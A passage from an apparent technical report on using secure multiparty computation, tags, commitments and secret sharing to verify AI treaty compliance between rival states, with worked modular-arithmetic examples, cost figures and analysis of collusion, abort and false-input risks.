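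Suppose the key is 7, split into shares of 60 for A and 48 for B. The tag for the value 27 is 7 × 27 = 189, which is 88 modulo 101. The tag is also split into shares, 30 for A and 58 for B. The tag of a sum is the sum of the tags, since 7 × 6 + 7 × 9 + 7 × 12 equals 7 × 27. The Beaver triples also have tags, so the parties can compute tags for products.

Now A cheats as before, and both sides read 17. To check it, each side multiplies its share of the key by 17 and subtracts the result from its share of the tag:

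- A gets 30 − 60 × 17 = −990, or 20.
- B gets 58 − 48 × 17 = −758, or 50.

These add up to 70. With the honest total of 27, the two results would have been 26 and 75, which add up to 101, or 0 modulo 101. Any sum other than 0 means someone has cheated, so B rejects the result.

To avoid detection, A would also have to shift the tag by 7 × (−10) = −70, which wraps around to 31. It would then announce 51 instead of 20, and the sum would be 0. But A does not know the key, and each of the 101 possible keys requires a different shift, so a guess succeeds with probability 1/101. If the arithmetic wraps around at a 128-bit prime instead of 101, the probability is below 1 in 10³⁸.

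A must not see B's 50 before announcing its own result, or it could announce 51. Both sides therefore publish commitments to their results, then open them.

The parties tag A's weights in a similar way. They take a tagged random number, say 30, and reveal it only to A. To enter a weight of 5, A announces 5 − 30, or 76. The parties add 76 to their shared 30 and update the tag to match. A then cannot change the 5 without failing the check, but the tag does not show that 5 is the weight in the model A really uses.

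Damgård, Pastro and colleagues proved SPDZ secure against a malicious adversary that controls all but one of the participants, so B needs to trust only itself. Most of the work happens in a preprocessing phase that can run before the inputs or the function are known. The later online phase is much faster and is unconditionally secure, so extra computing power would not help A forge a tag.

MPC with malicious security therefore gives its participants integrity, so a treaty proposal that calls for such a protocol has dealt with the false total of 17. It is a mistake to write only "MPC" and assume that every MPC protocol offers this protection.

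### Cut-and-choose and covert security

Yao's garbled circuits, the other main approach to two-party computation, need a different fix. One party, A, turns the agreed computation into a scrambled circuit, and B runs it without seeing the values inside. If A is malicious, it can scramble a different computation, such as one that always outputs "under 20".

In a technique called cut-and-choose, A prepares several scrambled copies, and B picks some at random and has A reveal how it made them. If A prepares ten copies and falsifies one, and B checks nine and runs the tenth, A escapes detection only if B runs the falsified copy, which happens one time in ten.

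B can reduce the risk by running many copies and accepting the majority answer. If A prepares 41 copies, of which B opens 20 and runs 21, A can change the majority answer only by falsifying at least 11 copies, and the chance that B opens none of them is about 1 in 9,000. B must also not complain if the copies disagree, because A could have built a copy that fails only for certain secret inputs. A would then learn something about B's questions from the complaint, as in the reaction attacks on homomorphic encryption. This protection requires preparing 41 circuits, while the semi-honest protocol needs one.

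The version with ten copies does not achieve malicious security, but it does achieve a weaker standard called covert security. *Black-Box Transformations from Passive to Covert Security with Public Verifiability* (Damgård, Orlandi and Simkin) describes this as a guarantee that honest parties will detect any misbehavior with some constant probability. Covertly secure protocols are easier to construct than maliciously secure ones. *Practical Covertly Secure MPC for Dishonest Majority* (Damgård, Keller and colleagues, 2012), a follow-up to SPDZ, includes a covertly secure protocol for generating certain encryption keys used in the preprocessing. Earlier work had assumed that the parties already had these keys.

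A 90% chance of detection would probably deter a state that fears sanctions, but a state that plans to leave the treaty next year might well take the risk.

In some covert protocols, when the honest party detects cheating, it can also compute a certificate that lets third parties check whether the accused party misbehaved.

### What protection against cheating costs

Song and colleagues measured the difference between semi-honest and malicious security for their robustness test. They tested a small network that recognises handwritten digits, with five layers of 256 neurons. They ran the test twice with MP-SPDZ, a general-purpose library that supports both kinds of protocol, and compared the results with those from their own specialised program.

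| Program | Secure against | Time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP-SPDZ | Semi-honest parties | 183 s | 1.26 TB |
| MP-SPDZ | Malicious parties | 586 s | 10.88 TB |
| Specialised program | Semi-honest parties | 4.3 s | 113 MB |

Malicious security took about 3.2 times as long and required about 8.7 times as much data. The times cover only the online phase, so they probably leave out some of the work. Sending 10.88 terabytes over the 10-gigabit connection in the paper's other experiments would take almost two and a half hours, so the slowdown over a real network could be closer to 8.7 times than to 3.2.

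The specialised program was over 40 times faster than the semi-honest MP-SPDZ run, so engineering mattered more here than the choice of adversary. Song and colleagues expect that a specialised malicious version could also be much faster than MP-SPDZ, but they have not built one.

Even semi-honest MPC is slow. *Federated Inference* (2026) reports that running neural networks with CrypTen, a semi-honest framework, took roughly 50 to 200 times as long as running them normally, not counting time spent sending data over a network.

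The largest recent test of malicious security in this group involves a market for training data. A buyer wants to know how much a dataset would improve its model, and the seller wants the answer to be high. Both sides have secrets and a motive to cheat, as A and B do in the test case. *SecDVA* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) protects the computation with SPDZ-style tags. The seller must also commit to its dataset beforehand and prove that it entered the same data. For a 32-megabyte dataset, this proof took about 2 milliseconds, compared with 119 seconds for an earlier method that computed a standard hash inside the MPC.

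The main computation took 8,572 seconds, or almost two and a half hours, on a single processor thread, and the parties exchanged 6,674 gigabytes. It estimated how training on the seller's data would change ViT-Tiny, a small image model, and covered only the model's last attention layer. The abstract mentions "large-scale models", but the MPC measurement used a model far smaller than a modern language model.

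Wang and colleagues consider general-purpose MPC with malicious security too inefficient for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Their design saves work by relying on a dealer, a third party that hands out the random numbers and tags before the computation. The dealer has to be semi-honest. If it handed out a false triple with a valid tag, the check would pass, so the design is "maliciously secure" only against cheating by the buyer or the seller.

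Older assessments of the overhead were more pessimistic. In *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022) called malicious MPC impractical, citing a 2021 result of up to 550 gigabytes and 657 seconds for a single example from a toy dataset. But for some operations, malicious security already added little overhead to semi-honest security. In *Pika* (Wagh, 2022), functions such as division and exponentiation take three rounds of messages with semi-honest security and four with malicious security. Wang and colleagues report that one of their central building blocks, which looks up a secret entry in a table, has about the same overhead as a semi-honest version.

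These figures come from different tasks and machines, so they can't be combined into a single estimate. Still, using MPC at all seems to slow computation more than adding protection against cheating does. If two rival states can accept a 50-fold or 200-fold slowdown, it would make little sense for them to assume that neither will cheat just to avoid a further slowdown of three to nine times.

### Convincing someone who did not take part

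Suppose A and B complete a SPDZ computation and announce that A used 17 units of compute. State C, which took no part, has little reason to believe them. A and B hold the whole key between them, so they can combine their shares, find that the key is 7, and produce a valid tag for any total they like. They might do so if they were allies who had both broken the treaty. A regulator has the same problem if an AI company runs a test with an auditor it pays and the two report the score.

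The tags do not protect A from B either. If the correct total is 17, B can publicly claim it was 27, and A cannot disprove this just by citing a check that only A and B carried out.

*Publicly Auditable Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Baum, Damgård and Orlandi, 2014) aims to let anyone check the result, even someone who took no part and even if all the participants are corrupt. It extends SPDZ with a public record containing commitments to the secret values, and an outsider can compute on these commitments.

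A small version works as follows. To commit to a reading m, a meter picks a random number r and publishes

64ᵐ × 122ʳ mod 607.

With the random numbers 2, 3 and 5, the commitments to 6, 9 and 12 are 483, 489 and 242. C multiplies them and gets 313 as the remainder. A and B announce the total, 27, and the sum of the random numbers, 10. C computes 64²⁷ × 122¹⁰, also gets 313, and accepts the total without seeing any site's figure.

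If A and B announce 17 instead, C gets 391 rather than 313 and rejects their answer. They could get 17 accepted by finding a different random number that gives 313. That is easy with numbers this small, but infeasible when the numbers have hundreds of digits and nobody knows how the two bases, here 64 and 122, are related.

The total is therefore correct whether or not A and B are honest, but secrecy still requires at least one honest participant. C also has to trust the meters and repeat the whole computation on the commitments, which is easy for three numbers but would take a lot of computing power for a large neural network.

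Later work also aims to show who cheated. *Publicly Accountable Robust Multi-Party Computation* (2022) describes applications, such as electronic voting and auctions, in which everyone should be able to identify a malicious party and hold it accountable. It also requires that such a party cannot force the others to start again or prevent them from getting a correct result. A treaty inspection would need similar guarantees.

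The participants can also convince outsiders by producing a zero-knowledge proof together. Normally a single prover knows all the secrets behind a proof. *Experimenting with Collaborative zk-SNARKs* (Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh, 2022) shows how several provers, each with its own secret, can use MPC to create one short proof that anyone can check. Suppose A and an ally have a joint limit of 20 units and have used 11 and 8. They could prove to B that their total is below 20 without telling B, or each other, how much each has used.

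Ozdemir and Boneh found that making the proof jointly over a fast connection took about as long as it would take a single prover, if most of the provers were honest. If all but one might be malicious, it took about twice as long. This overhead is small for MPC, but proving a neural network's output already takes a lot of computation with a single prover.

### How many servers have to be honest

Secrecy and correctness can also depend on different numbers of honest participants. Prio, a system that Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh published in 2017, collects statistics from many users without revealing any individual's data. Mozilla tested it for collecting Firefox usage data, and Apple and Google used it to gather statistics from their COVID-19 exposure notification apps.

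Each phone or browser splits its value into shares and sends one to each server. The servers add up the shares they receive and publish their sums, as A and B did with the meter readings. As long as one server is honest, the others cannot work out what any user reported, but the total is guaranteed to be correct only if all the servers are honest. If one server adds 40 to its sum, the total changes from 12 reported cases to 52, and nobody can detect the change.

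In Prio, each device sends a proof that its value is within the permitted range, so one device cannot report a thousand cases. The servers verify the proof without seeing the value. A user can still report a false value within the range.

As with the smart meters, this is reasonable for telemetry, where nobody gains much from a false total. If A and B each ran one server, each could protect its own secrets by being honest, but B would get a correct total only if A were honest too.

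*Secure Multiparty Generative AI* (Shrestha, Ravichandran and Kim, 2024) checks results by repeating the computation. It divides a language model's layers into parts and gives each part to three servers, which work on ordinary numbers rather than secret shares. The client compares the three outputs and accepts a result if a majority agree. Outputs only need to be close to count as agreeing, because honest machines with different graphics chips can produce slightly different numbers.

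The repetition gives the client integrity as long as most of the servers are honest, but if A controls two of the three servers for any part, it can choose what that part returns. Generating 150 tokens (word fragments) with the model Llama 3.1 8B took about 5 seconds on one machine and 212 seconds with the layers divided into two parts. The comparisons accounted for less than 2 of those 212 seconds. Shrestha and colleagues say that a single honest server is enough to keep the model secret. That seems too optimistic when there are three copies of every part, because one dishonest server from each group could together supply everything the servers hold.

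## Non-collusion assumptions in arrangements between rival states

Some MPC protocols protect a participant even if everyone else cheats, while others protect it only if certain participants never combine their data. How this difference affects two rival states depends on who runs the machines and whose secrets are on them. A proposal for "multiparty computation between A and B" could mean any of at least four arrangements.

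### Who has to trust whom

In the simplest arrangement, A and B each run one machine and enter their own secrets, as in the SPDZ example. With malicious security, each state needs to trust only its own machine. This requires no non-collusion assumption, because the only party A could collude with is B.

Now suppose a laboratory owns the model, and neither A nor B is supposed to obtain it. The laboratory splits each weight into two shares and gives one to a server run by A and the other to a server run by B. With arithmetic that wraps around at 101, as before, a weight of 5 might become 40 and 66, and anyone who has both shares can recover the weight. The laboratory runs neither server, so it can't protect itself by being honest and depends entirely on A and B keeping the shares apart.

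*Silent Guardians* (2026), which presents a two-server protocol for decision trees (a simple kind of machine-learning model), explains the non-colluding assumption in terms of t-privacy. A protocol has t-privacy if no group of t servers can reconstruct the secret, but t + 1 servers can. With two servers, t can only be 1, so the paper calls the assumption "inherent" to privacy in such protocols.

In a third arrangement, A and B run the computation themselves but get their Beaver triples, the random numbers used for multiplication, from a dealer. The *CrypTen* (2021) framework works this way. Its developers chose a trusted third party for efficiency and planned to add versions without one.

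In the earlier multiplication example, A's weight was 5, B's number was 8, the dealer's triple was 3, 4 and 12, and the two sides revealed the differences 2 and 4. Because the dealer knows the triple, it can tell B the 3, and B can add the revealed 2 to get A's weight. A can get B's number the same way if the dealer tells it the 4, since the revealed difference is also 4. The dealer can also falsify the result, since a triple of 3, 4 and 13 would give a product of 41 instead of 40. A and B could look for false triples by opening a random sample and checking the multiplication, but that would not detect a dealer that hands out correct triples and gives an ally a copy.

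Finally, A and B could bring in a neutral state, N, and split every secret so that any two of the three servers can reconstruct it. B then has to trust that N is not secretly working with A.

| Arrangement | Secrets stay hidden if | The result is correct if |
|---|---|---|
| A and B run a two-party protocol with malicious security | For each state, its own machine is secure | For each state, its own machine is secure |
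| A laboratory splits its weights between A's server and B's | A and B do not pool their shares | Both servers follow the protocol or, with SPDZ-style tags, at least one does and its share of the key stays secret |
| A and B use a dealer | The dealer helps neither side | The dealer's triples are correct and tags keep A and B from cheating |
| A, B and N each run a server, and any two can reconstruct | No two of them pool their shares | At least two are honest and the protocol checks for cheating |

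### What cryptographers mean by non-collusion

*Outsourcing Multi-Party Computation* (Kamara, Mohassel and Raykova, 2011) formally defines the non-collusion assumption. It studies "server-aided" MPC, in which the parties hand most of the work to a single powerful server that has no input and receives no output.

One of their protocols finds the items that two secret lists have in common. Suppose states A and B each have a list of AI chip serial numbers and suspect that smugglers have sold some chips twice under forged papers. The states agree on a secret key and use it to turn each serial number into several random-looking codes. The server compares the codes and returns the matches, but it can't read the serial numbers because it doesn't have the key. To hide a match without being detected, the server would have to guess correctly which codes belong to the same serial number.

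This protocol therefore protects against a server that tries to falsify the result, but not against one that shows B's codes to A. A has the key, so if serial numbers follow a known pattern, A can encode every possible one and compare the results with B's codes to recover B's whole list.

The standard definition of MPC security covers collusion, because it assumes that a single adversary controls all the corrupt parties and sees everything they see. Kamara and colleagues replace that adversary with several independent ones, which share no information outside the protocol. Informally, a non-colluding adversary is one "that avoids revealing any useful information to other parties". Independence is enough for a semi-honest adversary, which sends only the messages that the protocol prescribes. A malicious adversary could hide secrets in those messages, so the definition also requires that whatever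 it sends to another corrupt party be something that party could have generated from its own output.

The definition describes adversaries that do not collude, but the protocol does not prevent them from colluding. Kamara and colleagues say that prevention is not their goal, and they cite earlier protocols that do try to prevent collusion, using either physical ballot boxes and sealed envelopes or a trusted mediator through whom all messages pass.

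The main benefit of assuming non-collusion is efficiency. *Reuse It Or Lose It* (2015) gives the theoretical reason. If an outsourced protocol stayed secure when a malicious cloud colluded with one participant, the other participant could complete a two-party computation with far less work than the computation itself requires. At the time, only fully homomorphic encryption could achieve that. The saving matters a great deal if the participant is a phone, but probably less for two states with their own data centers, since each can run its half of a direct protocol.

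Kamara and colleagues also list reasons why collusion may be unlikely in practice. It may be infeasible or too costly, or the law, physical barriers or conflicting interests may prevent it. Different attackers might compromise different machines without being able to coordinate, for example when malware infects one and a dedicated attacker targets another. *P²RAG* (2026), a system for searching private documents, relies on this list fifteen years later. The example of uncoordinated attackers fits rival states badly, because the operator of one server may itself be the dedicated attacker targeting the other.

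### How shares come together without an agreement

"Collusion" suggests two willing partners, but the assumption also fails if one adversary gets hold of both shares in some other way.

Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking into any given server over the life of the treaty. If the break-ins are independent, an outsider has a 1% chance of getting both shares of the laboratory's weights. State A already runs one of the servers, so it needs to break into only State B's, and its chance is 10%. These figures are illustrative, but the tenfold gap shows why a design that is adequate against criminals may be inadequate against one of its own operators. A state's intelligence service may also be better at break-ins than the average hacker.

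Break-ins are not independent if both servers have the same weakness. If there is also a 5% chance of a common flaw that opens both machines at once, the outsider's probability rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595, about six times as high as before, and A's rises to 0.145.

A shared supplier can create such a flaw. The IETF's *DAP* (2025), a draft Internet standard for collecting statistics with systems like Prio, tells operators to avoid common dependencies that would let a single vendor reassemble the data. For example, if two servers both store unencrypted shares with the same cloud storage company, that company could combine them. According to *P²RAG*, the messaging service Signal spreads one of its systems over secure enclaves from different hardware platforms so that it doesn't have to trust one manufacturer. Using different companies may still not be enough, because two competing cloud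 providers in the same country are subject to the same courts and security services, and a government could order both to hand over their shares.

A could also deliberately plant a flaw in both servers, since they have to run compatible software and the two states may well develop it together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) warns that rivals who jointly build verification tools could insert "verification backdoors" that let them fake compliance. It suggests developing the tools in the open and paying large rewards for reported bugs, which would raise the chance that someone finds the backdoor.

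The non-collusion assumption can also fail through the dealer. If the dealer is a company or state allied with A, this doesn't require an explicit agreement with A's government, because an employee who copies the triples is enough.

In some designs, the inspected state controls all the parties from the start. A might offer to split its model between a ministry and a national university and invite B to rely on the result. Neither institution alone would know the weights, but A could give orders to both, so for B this is no better than a single server run by A.

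The thefts so far have broken secrecy, but theft can also break integrity. In the SPDZ example, suppose the key is still 7, but A holds 3 of it and B holds 4. The true total is 27, and the shares of its tag are 30 for A and 58 for B. If A breaks into B's machine and reads the 4, it learns that the key is 3 + 4 = 7 and can compute the tag of any total. For a total of 17, the tag is 7 × 17 = 119, which wraps around to 18.

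A lowers its share of the total by 10 and its share of the tag by 7 × 10 = 70, from 30 to −40, or 61. The tag shares now add up to 61 + 58 = 119, which is the tag of 17. The two sides then run the usual check:

- A gets 61 − 3 × 17 = 10.
- B gets 58 − 4 × 17 = −10.

These add up to 0, so B accepts a total of 17. B's machine ran the right program throughout, and A only had to read one number from it before the check. This also applies when A and B run the protocol directly, so the condition that "B needs to trust only itself" is hard to meet if A's spies are good.

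Two servers that willingly pool their key shares can forge tags in the same way. Besides the publicly auditable version of SPDZ, *Silent Guardians* describes a common defence in which all the servers take part in a joint zero-knowledge proof, so that they cannot change the output undetected even if they all collude. No such defence can preserve secrecy in a two-server design if both servers collude, because anyone with both shares can reconstruct the secret.

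### When A and B act together against others

A and B risk only their own secrets in a direct protocol, but in the other arrangements they may also hold the secrets of firms or smaller states.

In a hypothetical global register of AI chips, every state splits its chip count into two shares and sends one to each of two servers, run by rival states A and B. The servers publish only the world total. State C reports 14 thousand chips as the shares 60 and 55, which add to 14 modulo 101. If A and B combine their shares, they can recover C's count and every other state's. They can also agree on a false total and forge the tag meant to authenticate it.

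A and B may be rivals and still both want to know what C has. Bucknall and colleagues collect examples of rivals cooperating on strategic technology when it suited them. In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations, with the Soviet Union. More recently, the United States and China agreed to combat money laundering that uses cryptocurrency. These cases are benign, but they show that rivals can act together on a shared problem. Two leading AI powers might see a third state's program, or a firm with a better model than either of theirs, as such a problem.

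Rival states that try to collude risk being cheated by each other. If state A sends its shares of a laboratory's model first, state B can reconstruct the model and send nothing back. The states can largely avoid this by exchanging shares of a few weights at a time, so that a cheated state gives away only one batch.

By default, pooling leaves no trace. Copying a share doesn't change it, and the servers can combine their copies on a separate machine while the official computation continues. C would receive the same messages and see the same totals whether or not the servers had pooled their shares.

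The servers can also keep their shares and pool them years later, perhaps after a change of government makes the two rivals allies. The shares of the weights therefore have to stay apart for as long as the weights are worth stealing, even though the key for the tags only has to stay secret until the final check is over.

### The argument for using rivals

Many designers of two-server systems recommend competitors as operators. In *Pura* (2025), a face-recognition system, the servers belong to competing cloud providers, and the paper argues that these providers have no incentive to collude because collusion would risk their own interests. *MORSE* (2024), which presents a method for computing on shared data, argues that a company that reveals its shares gives its competitor evidence of a data leak. The competitor can then invoke privacy law against the company and take over its customers.

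*Private Queries on Public Certificate Transparency Data* (2019) is more cautious, calling the requirement for two non-colluding servers "perhaps unrealistic in many domains". It considers the assumption suitable for public logs of website certificates, because firms such as Google and Symantec may be financial competitors and would lose an advantage by sharing their data. *Prism* (2021), a system for searching several owners' databases, assumes that a majority of its servers do not collude, citing law and jurisdictional boundaries as well as economic reasons.

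Parts of this argument apply even better to rival states than to companies. If A gave B its shares of a powerful model, A would strengthen a military rival, and B could embarrass A by publicizing the leak. The two states also have separate courts and security services, so no single authority can order both servers to hand over their data. A and B are probably a safer pair than two allies if the danger is a voluntary agreement between the operators.

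Other parts of the argument do not apply to rival states. A company may fear a lawsuit or a fine, but A has much less to fear from B's privacy law. The evidence is also weaker than *MORSE* and *Pura* suggest. If B produces A's share, B might have stolen it, and the laboratory that created the share also knows it. *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, 2021) points out that in existing schemes a dishonest owner can use this knowledge to frame an honest server, so possession of a share doesn't prove who leaked it.

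Rivalry makes A and B less likely to share their data with each other willingly, but more likely to try to steal each other's shares through espionage. Whether rivals are a good choice overall depends on which effect is larger, and for two states with capable intelligence services, the increased risk of theft may well be.

### Leaving after seeing the result

A and B can avoid non-collusion assumptions by running a direct protocol, but then either side can leave once it has seen the result. At the end of the test case, each side holds a share of the model's score, and they have to exchange shares to learn it. If B's share arrives first, A can combine it with its own and see that the model has failed the test. A can then disconnect and blame the network, leaving B without the result.

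Malicious security does not prevent this. Kamara and colleagues use a definition that follows the standard notion of "security with abort", in which the corrupt parties receive their outputs first and can then decide whether the honest parties get theirs.

Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that no ordering of the messages solves the problem in general. He showed that when two parties try to toss a fair coin by exchanging messages over a fixed number of rounds, one of them can always bias the result by stopping at the right moment. More rounds can reduce the bias but not eliminate it. Some functions have fair two-party protocols, but no method works for every function unless a majority of the participants are honest.

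How much this matters depends on what A learns. In the compute case, A already knows its total from its own records, so it gains little by leaving at the last moment rather than refusing to take part. In the test case, A doesn't know the score in advance, so it could abort, retrain the model to hide the dangerous skill and ask for another run. If A had to commit to the weights before the first attempt, it couldn't swap models between attempts.

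The treaty could also require A to send its share first, since B is the one that needs the answer. B could then withhold the score from A, but that would do less damage to the inspection.

Another option is to treat repeated failures as a refusal. If an honest connection fails 2% of the time, and the failures are independent, three in a row happen by chance about 8 times in a million. A rule that counts three failures in a row as a violation would therefore rarely punish an honest state by accident. The rule would still need a way to establish who broke the connection, because otherwise B could cut the connection three times and accuse A.

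An honest majority largely removes the problem, because if any two of the servers run by A, B and N can reconstruct the score, B and N can finish without A.

### More servers

Adding a neutral party in this way improves fairness and reliability but makes it easier for A to steal the secret, because a share from either B or N is now enough. Under the earlier assumption of a 10% chance per server, A's chance of getting at least one share is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, almost double the 0.1 it had with only two servers.

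The designers could instead require all three shares. A would then have to break into both of the other servers to steal the secret, and would succeed with a probability of 0.01, but any one server could again block the result. Requiring more shares protects the secret better but makes the computation easier to block.

Adding servers also does little against a flaw they all share. With ten servers and all ten shares required, A would have to break into nine servers separately, which has a probability of one in a billion. But if there is a 5% chance of a flaw common to all ten, A's overall probability of success is still about 5%. After the first few servers, varying the hardware, software and operators is more useful than adding another copy.

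### Tracing and penalties

Servers can normally pool their shares without being detected, so some cryptographers have tried to make leaked shares traceable. Goyal, Song and Srinivasan imagine a collector who advertises online and pays each server $100 for its share. The collector supplies a function that disguises each share and a program that reconstructs the secret from the disguised versions. With ordinary secret sharing, a server can sell its share without risk because nobody can prove in court that it did.

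The scheme adds two procedures. One examines the collector's functions, the program and the disguised shares, and can identify a seller and produce evidence. The other lets a judge check that evidence. Except with negligible probability, a dishonest owner cannot produce valid evidence against an honest server, even if every other server helps. Rival states would especially need this guarantee, since a laboratory friendly to A would have a reason to frame B.

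The scheme works only if investigators obtain the disguised shares, for instance because the police catch the collector or the collector was working for the owner. Reconstruction must also require at least four shares. The scheme doesn't cover servers that compute the secret together and give the collector only the answer. Goyal and colleagues extend it to servers that compute on shared data, where the shares of intermediate values must also be traceable, but that version assumes the servers follow the protocol. They present tracing mainly as a deterrent.

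Later papers continue this work. *Traceable Secret Sharing* (Boneh, Partap and Rotem, 2024) offers more efficient constructions. *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) covers servers that pool their shares in a program that reveals the secret once a buyer adds enough further shares. *Towards Public Tracing* (Dey, Hajra and colleagues, 2026) works toward tracing that does not depend on a private investigator.

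These papers all deal with groups too small to reconstruct the secret alone. When a secret is split in two and A and B hold one share each, they can already reconstruct it together. They don't have to advertise or sell anything, so an investigator may never have a leaked program to examine.

Penalties could work alongside tracing. Gong, Kate and colleagues (2025), in *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing*, study mechanisms that deter share-holders from reconstructing a secret outside the agreed procedure, including when some are rational and others malicious. *Silent Guardians* suggests incentives that make collusion economically irrational. For instance, each operator could leave a deposit and lose part of it to whichever operator first proves that the other has colluded, so that each risks being reported by the other.

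The necessary deposits could be enormous for states. If a stolen model is worth $10 billion to A and there is a 20% chance that anyone will prove the theft, the penalty has to exceed $50 billion to make stealing unprofitable on average. A state seems unlikely to leave a deposit that large. Loss of access to chips or other treaty benefits might be a more realistic threat. The penalties would also have to differ for an operator that gave away its share and one that lost it in a break-in. Otherwise A could steal B's share and have B punished for the leak.

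### Dividing custody

Physical controls can make pooling harder. *Cryptε* (2019), a two-server system for statistical queries, suggests running one server inside a TEE, which moves some of the trust to the chip's maker, or having a trusted mediator monitor communication between the servers. The mediator can monitor the official connection but would miss data carried by courier on a hard drive. *Silent Guardians* uses a protocol in which the servers don't need to talk to each other, so there is no legitimate connection to monitor or misuse.

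The owner of the secret can also keep part of it. Shrestha and colleagues leave a language model's embedding layer and its first and last attention layers on machines that the owner controls. When Llama 3.1 8B is split across two groups of servers, the owner keeps about 1.5 billion of the 8 billion parameters, so even if all the servers pool what they have, they get only the other 6.5 billion. That is still most of the model, and the servers hold the actual weights rather than random-looking shares, so a capable state might be able to train replacements for the missing layers.

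Secret sharing can protect a model's weights even if A and B collude. According to *P²RAG*, the cryptocurrency company Coinbase runs a service on its own server and the user's device, and the service stays secure if someone compromises the device. The laboratory could similarly run a third server alongside those of A and B and require all three shares to reconstruct a weight. If a weight of 5 is split into shares of 40, 30 and 36, A and B can pool the 40 and the 30 and still learn nothing about the weight.

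If the protocol had malicious security against any two of the three participants, the laboratory would need to trust only its own machine, as A and B do in a direct protocol. But it would have to take part in every computation, and it could stop any test it expected its model to fail.

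## False inputs: an honest computation on the wrong model

In most of the compute examples so far, meters that B trusted supplied the figures for A's data centers. Without them, A enters the figures itself. It can enter 5, 6 and 6 instead of the true 6, 9 and 12, follow every rule of a maliciously secure protocol such as SPDZ, and get a correctly computed total of 17. The tags match because the two states made them for the numbers A entered. A zero-knowledge proof about those numbers would have the same weakness.

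### Why security proofs allow false inputs

Cryptographers call a multiparty protocol secure if a cheater can do no more harm in it than in an imaginary arrangement called the ideal model. In the ideal model, each party gives its input to a person everyone trusts, who computes the result, announces it and reveals nothing else.

A could hand the trusted person a note with "5, 6, 6" written on it, and the person would honestly announce 17. A protocol that lets A do the same therefore still meets the definition. Goldreich (1998) observes in *Secure Multi-Party Computation* that a party can always change its input before the protocol starts, and that even a trusted party could not prevent this.

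The definition stops A from basing its choice on B's secret input. In the test case, A cannot look at B's questions and then pick a model that does badly on them. But A can guess that an older, weaker model will look harmless whatever B asks. In the compute case, A needs only the limit of 20, which the treaty states.

Goldreich mentions one exception in a footnote. If the other parties can verify an input, a protocol can force its owner to either use the correct input or stay out. For example, the protocol could check signatures from the meters, though B would still have to trust the meters.

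### What B still has to find out

Cryptography alone leaves three questions open.

- Is the model that B tested the one A deploys? A could submit a harmless model for the test and serve a dangerous one to its users.
- Is the training record true? A could write a log of a small, permitted training run that never took place, and use the chips for something else.
- Has A left anything out? Suppose the meters are back and work perfectly, but A has moved 10 units of work to a fourth site that B doesn't know about. The meters at the other three sites truthfully report 5, 6 and 6.

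The last example produces the same total of 17 as before, although every input is now authentic.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides a verifier's job into four tasks that roughly match these questions. The verifier must check that A's declared uses of compute are accurate, that the declared models and data have the required properties, that A makes no undeclared use of its known data centers, and that A has no hidden data centers. HE and MPC mainly help with the second task, since they let B test a model without seeing its weights.

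A will probably cheat wherever B is least likely to notice. If B would detect a violation of the first three kinds 95% of the time but would find a hidden data center only 20% of the time, A's risk of being caught is about 20%. Replacing a test protocol that is secure only against semi-honest parties with one that is secure against malicious parties would not change that figure.

### Committing before the test

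A commitment to the weights helps with the first question. It stops A from swapping models between attempts at the test, and it gives B a fixed value to compare with whatever A runs later. A has to publish the commitment before B reveals anything about the test, and the test protocol has to check that the weights A enters match it.

Comparing two commitments won't show that they contain the same weights if A adds a new random number each time it commits. A can instead reuse the old random number or prove in zero knowledge that the weights match, though proofs about billions of weights take a lot of computation. Developers also update their models, and changing a single weight changes the hash, so the treaty would have to specify which updates require a new test.

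None of this helps if A commits to the harmless model and never deploys it. B has to connect the commitment to a physical event, such as the loading of weights onto the chips that serve A's users. If a device that B trusts monitors the loading and computes a commitment from the loaded weights, B can compare it with the commitment from the test. Even then, A could load the tested model and leave it idle while another model answers users, so B would also need evidence of which model is answering.

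Timing matters for training records too. Suppose A commits to a log of its chips' activity every evening, and B later picks some days at random and opens their logs. If B picks day 40, A cannot then rewrite that day's log, but A could have committed to a false log on the evening of day 40.

Suppose a power meter that B trusts was also running on day 40. If the log records the chips as idle and the meter recorded full power, B has caught A. A could avoid this by logging a permitted job that uses the same amount of power. To detect that, B would need to re-run samples of the declared work or get data from closer to the computation, such as a log taken inside the chips or on the cables between them.

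### The warhead template

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. Before a state gets credit for dismantling a warhead, they want to know that the object in the container is a warhead, but the state won't let them see its design.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain their solution with marbles in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags contain equally many marbles without telling him how many. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob checks nine pairs of his choice. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair, and Bob counts the contents.

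If each bag holds 30 marbles and each of the last two buckets already held 512, Bob counts 542 in both. He concludes that the bags were equal but can't tell how many marbles each held. If both bags were empty, he would count 512 twice and reach the same conclusion.

In the version for warheads, the marbles are bubbles that neutrons create in a detector. The inspected state, called the host, sends neutrons through two objects, the item it wants to dismantle and a reference warhead called the template. Suppose a real warhead lets through enough neutrons to make 300 bubbles at one position. The host secretly preloads two detectors with 700 bubbles each, so that both finish at about 1,000, a total the two sides agreed on beforehand, and the inspector sees only that total.

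If the item is a fake that produces 400 bubbles, the host might preload its detector with only 600 to bring the total to 1,000. But the inspector decides at the last moment which detector goes with which object. Half the time, the detectors would be swapped, and the template would finish at 900 and the fake at 1,100. Those gaps of 100 are well above the 32 or so by which chance normally moves a count of 1,000.

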